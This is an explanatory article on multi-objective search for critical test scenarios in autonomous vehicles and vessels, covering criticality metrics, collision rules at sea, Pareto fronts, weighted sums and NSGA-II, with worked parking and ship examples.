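# Multi-objective search for critical test scenarios in autonomous vehicles and vessels, and the trade-off between severe and varied failures

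## What is a critical scenario, and how do testers search for one?

Multi-objective search for critical test scenarios is a way to test the software that controls autonomous cars and ships. An algorithm sets up traffic situations in a simulator, runs the software through each one, scores the results on two or more measures, and uses the scores to choose which situations to try next. The goal is to find situations where the software fails, for instance by letting a car hit a pedestrian or a ship pass too close to another vessel. Because the search pursues several measures at once, it returns a set of situations with different trade-offs between them, instead of a single worst case. Much of the research concerns the tension between finding the most severe failures and finding varied ones.

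### Why testers look for failures in simulation

Road testing alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe, because deaths are rare per mile driven. The trade-press article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate were p deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1.09 per 100 million, that chance falls to 5% after about 275 million miles, so a developer would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate is lower. *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock behind this calculation, concluded that fully demonstrating safety could take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the fleets of that time tens or even hundreds of years. Fleets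 have grown since, but after each major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence.

Simulation lets testers repeat dangerous situations cheaply and without harm. The results are only as good as the simulator, and Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, call building a faithful one a challenge on its own. Dangerous situations are also rare, so a simulator that replayed ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its runs on uneventful trips. Testers therefore search for critical scenarios, which Zhang and colleagues define as scenarios that cause a potential risk of harm.

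### The parts of a search problem

An automated valet parking system is a good example because it is small enough to map completely. The driver leaves the car at the entrance of a car park and the car drives itself to a free space. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) tests an industrial version in a commercial simulator. A pedestrian steps into the car's path from the right, from a spot hidden from the car's sensors. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), which uses a similar set-up, gives a pillar or a parked vehicle as typical hiding places.

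The parking software is the system under test, and the car it controls is the ego vehicle. Sorokin and colleagues varied three inputs: the car's speed (0.3 to 3 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 metres per second) and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk (0 to 5 seconds into the run). A scenario is a fully specified situation that the simulator can run, defined here by one value for each input. The search space is the set of all scenarios within those ranges, here a three-dimensional box.

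Some papers use "scenario" more loosely. *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a functional scenario (a description in words, such as "a car cuts in from the right"), a logical scenario (the same situation with parameters and ranges) and a concrete scenario (one value for every parameter). A logical scenario corresponds to a search space, and from here on "scenario" means a concrete scenario. Searching within one logical scenario limits the diversity of failures, because it cannot find a failure that needs a different road layout or a second pedestrian.

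An objective, or fitness function, is a number that the tester computes from a finished run. Sorokin and colleagues used two. One is the car's speed when it was closest to the pedestrian, and the other is an "adapted distance", a score that combines the gap ahead of the car with the gap to its side. Sorokin and Kerscher (2024) tested a parking system with the same two objectives in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*. They explain that the score reaches 1 at a collision and approaches 0 as the distance grows.

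The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, and it is based on a safety requirement. Sorokin and Kerscher require the car to keep at least 0.8 metres from other objects whenever it is moving. Their oracle marks a run as a failure if the adapted distance exceeds 0.8 while the car moves faster than 0.1 metres per second. The adapted distance is a score, so this 0.8 is not in metres, unlike the 0.8 in the requirement.

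The scenarios that the oracle marks as failures form the failure region, whose shape is usually unknown. For the parking system, Sorokin and colleagues approximated it by simulating all 15,625 combinations of 25 evenly spaced values for each input, which took about 43 hours. They then applied three increasingly strict oracles. With a score above 0.7 and a speed above 1 metre per second, 558 runs (3.6%) failed. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 and 2 metres per second left 90 failures (0.6%), and raising the score threshold to 0.9 left 62 (0.4%). The software was the same each time, so a failure rate means little unless the oracle is also reported.

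Brute force quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Testing every combination of six inputs instead of three, at the same resolution and the same ten seconds or so per run, would take about 77 years.

### Measuring how close a car came to harm

Criticality here means how close a run came to harm. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines it more broadly, as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues, and reviews many formulas that each measure part of that risk.

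The simplest measure of criticality is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and anything else during the run. Testers calculate it from the recorded positions. Every collision has a smallest distance of zero, so testers cannot use this measure to rank one collision above another.

Time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to Hayward in 1972, is the predicted time at a given moment until two road users would occupy the same position. The prediction uses a motion model, which usually assumes constant velocity. When one car follows another, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. If the two are not predicted to reach the same position at the same time, the value is infinite. Testers usually score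 a whole run by the lowest value that occurred.

Westhofen and colleagues warn that time to collision works well for car-following but poorly at intersections, and the parking example shows why. Suppose the car is 6 metres from the point where the paths cross and moves at 2 metres per second, while the pedestrian is 2 metres from that point and walks at 1 metre per second. The pedestrian gets there after 2 seconds and the car after 3, so a model that treats both as points predicts no contact and gives an infinite time to collision. But a car 1.8 metres wide would hit the pedestrian, because its side would pass within about 10 centimetres of the centre of their body. Westhofen and colleagues recommend modelling road users as shapes instead of points and combining several measures. Their alternatives include the distance and time of closest encounter, which stay finite when the paths miss.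 In this example, the closest encounter is about 0.9 metres after 2.8 seconds, which clearly indicates danger.

### Ships, and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea

Closest encounter is also the standard idea at sea, where navigators speak of the distance and time at the closest point of approach (DCPA and TCPA). If r is the other vessel's position relative to the own ship, the vessel under test, and v is its relative velocity, then for constant courses and speeds

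TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²  and  DCPA = |r + v × TCPA|.

If an own ship heads north at 10 knots and another vessel, 3 nautical miles to the north and 2 to the east, heads west at 10 knots, the formulas give a TCPA of 15 minutes and a DCPA of 0.7 nautical miles. Whether that is dangerous depends on the thresholds used. Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos (2021), in *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques*, call an encounter hazardous if the closest approach still lies ahead, the DCPA falls inside a safety circle around the own ship, the vessels are already within 1 nautical mile of each other, and the TCPA is under 10 minutes. The example does not yet meet the last two conditions. Their case study, in which a small cargo ship meets a sailing boat and a high-speed craft off Norway, has 18 varied inputs, compared with three for the parking system.

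A ship must follow traffic rules as well as keep a safe distance from other vessels. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as the COLREGs, set out what each vessel must do when two are in sight of one another, depending on the type of encounter. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, on opposite or nearly opposite courses, both must turn to starboard (right). In a crossing encounter, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid passing ahead. The own ship in the example is in that position. A vessel is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side, and it must keep clear. In crossing and overtaking encounters, the other vessel should at first hold its course and speed.

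A ship can pass at a comfortable distance and still fail, for example by turning to port in a head-on encounter. Writing an oracle that detects such failures takes judgement. Bolbot and colleagues point out that the COLREGs lack quantitative criteria for categorising what an autonomous ship does and rely on the crew's judgement. For example, testers have to choose how nearly opposite two courses must be to count as head-on, and two studies may well choose different angles.

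*On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 studies of ship navigation algorithms from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 82% defined safety by the distance at, or time to, the closest point of approach (DCPA or TCPA), and only 48% followed the international collision regulations (COLREGs). Most of the studies (86) tested the algorithm in simulation, but on no more than 12 scenarios.

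### Criticality, severity, likelihood and number of failures

Papers in this field often conflate four quantities that can conflict. Three example parking runs illustrate this. In run A, the car passes a pedestrian at 3 metres per second with 10 centimetres to spare. In run B, it rolls into the pedestrian at 0.3 metres per second, and in run C, it hits the pedestrian at 2.5 metres per second.

B and C tie as the most critical runs by smallest distance, with A just behind. B and C differ greatly in severity, meaning how bad the outcome was. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so C involves about 70 times as much as B. Run A had no impact, but its speed at the closest point, one of the two parking objectives, describes how bad a collision might have been. There are three failures if the oracle counts near misses and two if it counts only contact.

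Some methods train a model on past simulations to predict how likely a new scenario is to cause a failure before anyone runs it. Porres and colleagues, for instance, use a neural network to select ship encounters that are likely to be challenging. A prediction of 90% is the model's estimate of the probability that the oracle will mark a failure. It doesn't measure how hard the impact would be or how often the situation arises in real traffic. Zhang and colleagues define risk in the engineering sense as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so this kind of search measures at best part of risk.

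Some measures mix these quantities on purpose. Westhofen and colleagues describe a "crash index" that multiplies a variant of time to collision by a severity estimate based on speed. More often, the mixing comes from loose wording. Sorokin and Kerscher write in their abstract that their method finds "more critical" test cases, but their main result is the average number of distinct failures found, which was 93 for their method, 69 for an earlier method and 28 for random search. Some of their other scores use the objective values, but the count does not show that the failures were worse.

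### The search loop and its baseline

In each round of the search, the algorithm proposes a batch of scenarios, the simulator runs them, and the tester's code computes the objectives and applies the oracle. The algorithm keeps the best-scoring scenarios and makes the next batch from them by changing an input slightly or combining the inputs of two scenarios. In the parking study, Sorokin and colleagues ran 40 scenarios per round for 50 rounds, a total of 2,000 simulations.

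An oracle returns only pass or fail, so it cannot guide the search early on, when every run passes. An objective such as distance can, because a run that passes with 1 metre to spare is a better starting point than one that passes with 5. With two or more objectives, however, it is no longer obvious which run is best, since one may come closer while another goes faster.

Random search is the baseline. It draws as many scenarios as the guided search, but picks them at random and ignores the scores. On the parking system, based on the failure rates from the grid, 2,000 random scenarios should contain about 71 failures under the loosest oracle and 8 under the strictest. Random search will almost certainly find a failure there, so a guided method has to improve on it by finding more failures, worse ones or more varied ones. If only one scenario in a million failed, a random search of 2,000 scenarios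 would find a failure about once in 500 attempts, and guidance would matter far more.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, insist on comparing a search method with random search, since the method may succeed only because the problem is easy. Their example is an award-winning program-repair method that bred candidate patches in groups of 40. On half of its test programs, it needed 41 attempts or fewer on average, so it typically found a patch in the random starting group, before any breeding.

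### Comparing two methods that rely on chance

Both random search and guided search give different results each time they run. Arcuri and Briand give an example in which three runs of random testing find their first failure after 24, 2 and 274 tests. The average is 100, which is not close to any of them. A fair comparison therefore runs each method many times from independent random starts. Of the 16 papers from 2009 that Arcuri and Briand reviewed, only six showed at least 30 repetitions, and about half relied on a single run.

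Researchers then usually apply the Mann–Whitney U test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It pools and sorts the results of both methods, then checks whether one method's results rank higher than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equivalent, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Because the test uses ranks, one extreme run cannot dominate the result as it could in an average. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) notes that the test, often described as a comparison of medians, also responds to the shape of the two distributions.

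With enough repetitions even a trivial difference becomes significant, so a p-value needs an effect size beside it. The usual one here is Vargha and Delaney's A12, the probability that a run of one method gives a higher value than a run of the other, counting ties as half. With m runs of the first method, n of the second, and R as the sum of the first method's ranks,

A12 = (R/m − (m + 1)/2) / n.

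Suppose one method finds 5, 7 and 9 failures in three runs and another finds 4, 6 and 8. The first method's results rank 2, 4 and 6, so their rank sum R is 12 and A12 is (4 − 2)/3, or 0.67. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since the first method finds more failures in six of the nine pairs. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Sorokin and colleagues call an effect large when A12 is above 0.71 or below 0.29. If smaller values of the measure are better, a low A12 favors the first method.

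Studies that compare many methods under several oracles should also correct for the number of statistical tests, because 20 comparisons at the 0.05 level will produce about one false positive on average even if the methods perform equally. A12 measures how often one method beats another, not by how much. If one method finds 31 failures in every run and another finds 30, A12 is 1, its maximum, even though the difference is one failure.

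## Why does a search with several objectives return a front instead of one worst case?

With a single objective, a tester can put all the runs in order and report the one at the top. With two objectives, some pairs of runs have no clear order. Take five hypothetical runs of the parking system (the letters have nothing to do with the three runs used earlier):

| Run | Smallest distance to the pedestrian (m) | Speed at that moment (m/s) |
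|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| E | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Passing closer to the pedestrian and driving faster are both less safe, so the search minimizes distance and maximizes speed. None of the five cars touches the pedestrian, so the example illustrates criticality rather than actual severity.

### Dominance, the Pareto set and the Pareto front

In run B the car came closer to the pedestrian and was moving faster than in run D, so B is more dangerous no matter how a tester weighs distance against speed. B is more dangerous than E for the same reason. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every objective and more dangerous on at least one.

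To write this formally, let f₁ to fₘ be the objectives and let the search minimise all of them. An objective that the search should maximise, such as speed, gets a minus sign. Scenario x dominates scenario y when

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j.

The Pareto set contains every scenario in the search space that no other scenario dominates, and the Pareto front contains the objective values of those scenarios. For the parking system, the set consists of combinations of car speed, pedestrian speed and starting time, while the front consists of pairs of distance and speed. Two quite different scenarios can have the same objective values and therefore share a point on the front.

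Among the five runs, B dominates D and E, and no run dominates A, B or C. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, call two solutions incomparable when neither dominates the other. A, B and C are all incomparable with one another, and together they form the front. A is the worst run by distance and C is the worst by speed, so no run is the worst overall. B is extreme on neither measure and is on the front only because no other run dominates it. B is therefore a counterexample to the common description, used by Tang and colleagues, of each solution on a front as optimal on at least one objective.

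A front depends on which scenarios have been run. If a sixth run passed at 0.2 metres and 1.0 metre per second, it would dominate A and remove it from the front. D and E would both be on the front if nobody had simulated B. A search algorithm such as NSGA-II compares only the scenarios it has run, so it returns an estimate of the true front.

The oracle's pass or fail verdict also doesn't affect which runs are on the front. The parking requirement is to keep at least 0.8 metres away while moving, so A, B and E fail, while C and D pass. The front still includes C and leaves out E.

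Dominance compares measured values without allowing for error, which is risky when a simulator gives different results for the same scenario. Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated each setting of a driving scenario 30 times and found that the smallest distance between two cars varied by up to several metres, because messages between parts of the software arrived at irregular times. With that much noise, B's 10-centimetre lead over E would be meaningless, and a run could reach the front by luck. In their main experiments, the search with no correction for noise reported the best-looking fronts. When they re-ran the scenarios on each front 30 times and averaged the results, most of the differences between methods disappeared.

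### Why fixed weights never pick run B

An older way to handle several objectives is to add them up with fixed weights and search for the best total. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on an interface for multi-objective optimisation, traces the method to Zadeh in 1963. Only the ratio of the two weights matters here, so the total for a parking run can be

score = speed − k × distance,

where k is the extra speed, in metres per second, that the tester considers as bad as being one metre closer. The search looks for the highest score.

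| Run | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2.25 | Score at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.275 | −0.6 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.35 | −1.4 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.725 | −2.3 |
| E | 0.6 | −0.15 | −1.2 |

C wins when k is below 2.25, A wins when k is above 2.25, and they tie at 2.25. B beats A only if k is below 2, and it beats C only if k is above 2.4. No value of k meets both conditions, so B never wins.

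On a plot with distance on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, runs with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope k. Raising the score moves this line up and to the left, so the highest-scoring run is the last one it touches. B, at a distance of 0.5 metres and a speed of 1.4 metres per second, lies just below the line from A to C, which passes through 1.475 metres per second at that distance. Whatever the value of k, at least one of A and C therefore scores higher than B. If B's speed had been 1.5, it would have won, but only for k between 2.2 and about 2.33.

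This is a general property of weighted sums. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, gives two theorems about it. If all the weights are positive, the winner is always Pareto-optimal. Conversely, each point on the front can be reached by some choice of weights if the front has no dents, or more exactly if the objective values, together with everything worse than them, form a convex region. *ParetoChat* calls points like B "unsupported" and warns that a weighted sum may miss them when the front is dented or the options form a discrete set, as the five runs do. Engineers have long known about this limitation, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) attributes the observation to Koski in 1985 and to Das and Dennis in 1997.

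If the front is concave along its whole length (with both objectives minimized), a weighted sum can reach only its two ends. Emmerich and Deutz give an example where it does even worse. The goal is to find rectangles with a large area and a short perimeter. Every square is Pareto-optimal, but with equal weights there is no best square, because past a certain size the score keeps improving as the square grows.

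Other ways of combining the objectives can find B. A tester could select B by looking for the closest pass among runs at 1.3 metres per second or more. Or they could rescale both objectives so that the best value among the runs on the front is 0 and the worst is 1, then score each run by its worse value. A and C each score 1 and B scores 0.67, so choosing the lowest score selects B. These methods still return one run at a time, though, and the tester has to choose the threshold or the scale first.

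### Deciding the trade-off before seeing it

Setting k to 1 treats passing one metre closer as exactly as bad as driving one metre per second faster. Few testers could defend that value, or any other, before they know what the system does. The result also depends on the units. With both weights at 1, the search picks C if distance is in metres and A if it is in centimetres.

Adding objectives together without choosing weights still sets a trade-off between them. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) add a reward for collisions to penalties for uncomfortable and unnatural driving. Every term in this sum has a weight of 1, so the scale of each term sets the trade-off, although they present the method as a way to avoid tuning weights. Despite the title, the search returns one best sequence of actions for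 the vehicle it controls, not a front. It caused a collision in 85% of search episodes, compared with 75.6% without the penalties, but these rates don't measure how severe the collisions were.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, criticise methods that train a model to generate dangerous traffic for the same reason. With fixed weights, a model covers only one point on the front, and changing the preference usually requires retraining, which takes a lot of computation. They train two models, one that favours provoking failures and one that favours realistic driving, and blend their parameters in a proportion that the user sets afterwards. Their method still picks the final scenario from each batch of candidates by a weighted score, so it would not choose a run like B from any one batch.

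Changing the weights also takes time in a search that uses no trained generator. At about ten seconds per simulation, a parking search of 2,000 runs takes between five and six hours, so trying ten different weightings would take more than two days. The tester could re-score the stored runs without new simulations, but the search had already concentrated those runs on scenarios that the old weights favored.

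A front lets people see the results before they choose among them. Emmerich and Deutz give the example of a car buyer who compares price and top speed on the front and then picks one car. A tester doesn't have to pick just one failure and can examine A, B and C in turn, perhaps finding that the car under test braked late in one and never detected the pedestrian in another.

### The conflicts that testers build in

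A front with more than one point needs objectives that pull against each other, and which ones do is largely up to the tester.

In the parking example, both objectives measure danger, but they conflict because the car brakes when its software works. When a pedestrian steps out close to the car, the car slows down, so the closest passes tend to be slow. Fast passes tend to happen when the pedestrian stays far enough away for the car to keep going. A run can be both close and fast only if the braking fails.

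Other testers trade off severity, or some other measure of trouble, against staying close to normal conditions. Nie and colleagues note that without this restraint, an aggressive search for collisions can produce vehicles that spin in place or make impossible turns to hit the ego vehicle. They think some restraints should not be objectives, because no amount of danger should make up for an invalid path, such as one that goes through a building. Their own danger objective measures how likely a scenario is to cause a failure or a near miss, not how severe it would be.

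Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025), in *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, apply the idea to vessels that follow a list of waypoints, the positions a vessel must pass through in order. Their search moves the waypoints as little as possible while making the vessel's path as unstable as possible:

change = √(sum of the squared distances that the waypoints moved)

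instability = sum over all legs of (length sailed on the leg / original length of the leg)

The number of positions that the simulator recorded approximates the length sailed. Neither objective involves a collision, so the trade-off is between disturbing the vessel's navigation and keeping the disturbance small. Part of the conflict comes from the instability formula, which divides by the length of the original leg. If the search moves the waypoint at the end of a 1,000-metre leg 400 metres sideways, the new leg is 1,077 metres long, and the instability rises by about 8% even when the vessel sails it perfectly.

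Testers also weigh a crash's severity against whether a competent driver could have avoided it. A search that optimizes only for severity will find pedestrians who jump in front of cars that have no time to brake, and such crashes reveal little about the software. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a tension between pushing a system to its limits and not failing it unfairly, and concludes that testers need a compromise. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 review found that most studies recorded a failure without considering whether the vehicle could have avoided it. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, write that existing studies often still lack a principled way to determine this.

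*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) offers a rough test that a computer can apply to any recorded collision. The collision counts as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance of

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed and 6.5 m/s² is an assumed maximum braking rate. Picture a car driving at constant speed into a stationary obstacle, with no room to either side. At 20 metres per second it has 40 metres of clear road two seconds before impact and needs about 32 to stop, so the crash was avoidable. At 30 metres per second it has 60 metres and needs about 71, so the crash was unavoidable. The faster crash has 2.25 times the impact energy, and a search that wants both severe and avoidable collisions has to trade one against the other. *Teach-to-Crash* itself treats the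 result as weak evidence, because the test knows nothing about how a particular vehicle steers or brakes.

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if some other configuration of the car's path planner would have prevented it. They compared a search that first finds a collision and then looks for such a configuration with one that looks for both at once. The combined search found more avoidable collisions. The two-step search sometimes found none, and they explain that its first step may settle on collisions too severe for any configuration to avoid.

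In Klikovits and Arcaini's scenario, another car ignores a stop sign. Their search minimises the distance between the cars and also the other car's speed, as a shortcut to finding avoidable collisions, on the grounds that fast collisions are more often unavoidable. The search in the parking study favours a higher speed, though for a different vehicle. The tester chooses the direction in both cases, so two fronts with similar axes can mean nearly opposite things.

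The last kind of conflict is between severity and difference from the failures already found. If a pedestrian who starts walking after 2.0 seconds gets hit, one who starts after 2.1 seconds will often get hit in much the same way, and a search for severity alone can return many such near-copies. Sorokin and colleagues describe how DeepJanus, a tool for testing deep-learning systems, keeps an archive of earlier tests and treats a candidate's distance from that archive as an objective. Unlike distance or speed, this objective depends on the search's history. A scenario that is far from the archive in round 5 may be close to it by round 20, so the front can move even though the system under test hasn't changed.

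Some searches do not include danger among their objectives. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a search that maximises the number and variety of interactions among vehicles while using as few vehicles as possible. Its front shows how much variety each extra vehicle adds, but not how bad the outcomes are.

### When the front is a single point, and when it is almost everything

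If one run is the worst on every objective, the front shrinks to one point. Suppose the tester of the five parking runs preferred slow passes, perhaps to find near misses that the software should have handled easily. Run A is both the closest and the slowest, so it would dominate the other four and be the single worst case. The front also shrinks to one point when two objectives always rank the runs in the same order. If every run has the same constant closing speed, for example, the run with the smallest gap also has the shortest time to collision, so the second objective adds nothing.

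The front can also be a single point when objectives conflict, if the system fails badly enough. A parking run that hit the pedestrian at 3 metres per second, the top of the car's speed range, would have the smallest possible distance and the highest speed, so it would dominate every slower or more distant run. A wide front in this example means the software does at least some braking.

Adding an objective can bring more scenarios onto the front. Apart from exact ties, the scenarios already there stay, because each rival that was worse on some measure is still worse on it. Suppose the tester also wants avoidable near misses and records how long the pedestrian was visible before the closest moment: 1.0 second in run A, 1.5 in B, 0.8 in C, 2.5 in D and 2.0 in E. B no longer dominates D or E, since both gave the car more warning, and all five runs are now on the front.

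Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, work out how quickly this happens. Take two random solutions and m independent objectives with no ties. The chance that the first is better on all of them is 1/2ᵐ, and the same goes for the second, so the chance that one dominates the other is

2 × 1/2ᵐ = 1/2ᵐ⁻¹.

If the objectives are independent, the chance that one of two runs dominates the other is one half for two objectives, one eighth for four and 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is higher when objectives tend to agree and lower when they conflict. Among the five parking runs, with their original two objectives, only two of the ten pairs show dominance, compared with the five expected from independent objectives.

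They also counted the Pareto-optimal solutions in small artificial problems with randomly generated objectives. Fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. Real measures of driving danger usually overlap more than random ones do, so their fronts probably grow more slowly, but if a tester keeps adding objectives, the front will eventually include most of the simulated scenarios. The search also becomes less effective, because dominance no longer distinguishes which scenarios to build on.

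Software testers often have far more than four objectives, for example one for every branch of a program that a test should reach. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes algorithms for this situation, such as MOSA, which pursue each objective separately and archive the best tests for the objectives achieved. This approach suits separate requirements that a test either meets or doesn't, but it suits trade-offs less well. An archive that kept only the best parking run for each of the two original objectives would hold A and C and drop B, as the weighted sum did.

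## How does a search algorithm find the front, and how is the front scored?

A search can simulate only a small share of the possible scenarios, so it uses the results of each round to choose which to try next. Testers most often use NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It maintains a fixed-size population of scenarios, breeds new ones from it, and after each round keeps the best of the old and new combined.

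### One round of NSGA-II

The search starts from a random population of scenarios. Plain random draws can bunch together, so some testers use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are scenarios and takes one value from each slice. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) starts this way with 20 scenarios in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car. In the more detailed of its two simulators, a three-hour search allowed about 360 runs, or 18 populations of 20.

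After simulating a population, the algorithm sorts the runs into successive fronts. Runs that no other run dominates get rank 1. Among the remaining runs, those that no other dominates get rank 2, and so on until every run has a rank.

This example adds run F to the five earlier parking runs. In run F, the car passed 0.55 metres from the pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second. The population has room for three runs, and A, B and E have just produced C, D and F.

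| Run | Smallest distance (m) | Speed at that moment (m/s) | Rank | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| F | 0.55 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.29 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1 | infinite |
| E | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | infinite |
| D | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2 | infinite |

Run F was slightly farther from the pedestrian than B and slightly faster, so neither dominates the other. That leaves four runs of rank 1 for three places, and NSGA-II decides between them by crowding distance, which measures how far a run's objective values lie from those of its neighbours. The algorithm orders the runs of one rank by each objective in turn and adds up, over the objectives,

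(value of the next run − value of the previous run) / (largest value − smallest value).

The runs at either end of the order get an infinite distance, so A and C are safe. For the other two,

B: (0.55 − 0.2)/0.8 + (1.5 − 0.8)/1.8 = 0.438 + 0.389 = 0.83

F: (1.0 − 0.5)/0.8 + (2.6 − 1.4)/1.8 = 0.625 + 0.667 = 1.29.

B has the smaller distance, so the algorithm drops it, although no run dominates it. F replaces it as the compromise between A and C. Like B, F lies below the straight line from A to C, so a weighted sum would never have picked it.

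Standard NSGA-II computes these distances once and then removes all the surplus runs together, which can leave gaps in the front. If seven runs lie evenly along a straight front, the five in the middle tie, and the algorithm may delete three neighbours in a row. *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) describes a version that prevents such gaps by removing one run at a time and updating its neighbours' distances before removing the next.

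The three survivors then become parents. Deb and colleagues left most of the breeding method to the user, as *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) points out, but they suggested choosing parents by binary tournament. The algorithm draws two runs at random and takes the one with the better rank, or the one with the larger crowding distance if the ranks are equal. Runs at the ends of the front have infinite crowding distance, so they win these ties and produce more than their share of offspring.

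Crossover combines two parents. *Running Time Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) gives 0.9 as the original and usual probability of applying it to a pair. For numerical inputs, testers often use simulated binary crossover, which places two children symmetrically around the parents' average. If the parents' cars drive at 1.0 and 2.0 metres per second, the children's might drive at 1.1 and 1.9, or at 0.9 and 2.1. Mutation then shifts individual inputs by random amounts. A common setting gives each of n inputs a 1 in n chance of changing, so one input changes per scenario on average.

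Scenarios that are not a fixed list of numbers need their own crossover and mutation operators. In *EVITA*, the tool from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, a scenario contains a varying number of vehicles. Crossover cuts each parent's list of vehicles at a random point and swaps the tails, so the children may have more or fewer vehicles than either parent. Mutation can move a vehicle up to 50 metres along its lane, change its starting speed or destination lane, or add or remove a vehicle. These changes can produce impossible scenarios, such as two cars in the same spot, so the tool checks each new scenario before simulating it.

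Finally, the simulator runs the offspring, and the algorithm pools them with their parents and sorts again. Because parents compete with their offspring, a non-dominated run stays in the population unless its front has more runs than the population can hold.

### What crowding distance overlooks

Crowding distance depends only on objective values. Suppose the search finds a run G with exactly the same distance and speed as F but a different cause. In F, the pedestrian steps out early in front of a slow car, and in G, the pedestrian steps out late and a fast car brakes too little. The front now contains A, B, F, G and C. Whichever of F and G comes first in the sorted order has a crowding distance of only 0.12. If the algorithm can keep only four runs, it deletes that run and keeps B, which may be the same accident as F with the pedestrian a tenth of a second later.

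Two nearly identical scenarios may also have objective values far apart because the software brakes in one and not in the other, and NSGA-II treats them as well spread. Testers who want varied accidents have to measure variety separately, for example on the inputs or on the vehicles' recorded paths.

### Other ways to search for a front

AGE-MOEA, which Annibale Panichella introduced in 2019, sorts runs into fronts in the same way but replaces crowding distance. It first estimates whether the front bulges, is flat or has a dent. It then scores each run by its distance from its neighbours, measured to suit that shape, and its closeness to the ideal point, which combines the best value on each objective (here 0.2 metres and 2.6 metres per second). A run can therefore score well partly by being dangerous on both measures, whereas crowding distance depends only on spacing.

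In a particle swarm, scenarios move through the search space instead of breeding. Each one continues in its previous direction while being pulled towards the best point it has visited and towards a leader. OMOPSO, a multi-objective swarm algorithm, takes its leaders from the runs that no other run dominates and chooses among them by crowding distance, so it also does not take into account how the inputs differ.

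NSGA-II works poorly with many objectives. With ten independent objectives, dominance is so rare that nearly every run has rank 1, and selection depends almost entirely on crowding distance. NSGA-II gives an infinite distance to the runs with the highest and lowest values on each objective, which protects them from being dropped. Ten objectives can therefore produce up to 20 protected runs, enough to fill a population of 20, and up to half of them would be kept for being the safest on some measure. NSGA-III, a later version for many objectives, spreads a set of directions evenly across the objective space and keeps the runs closest to each one.

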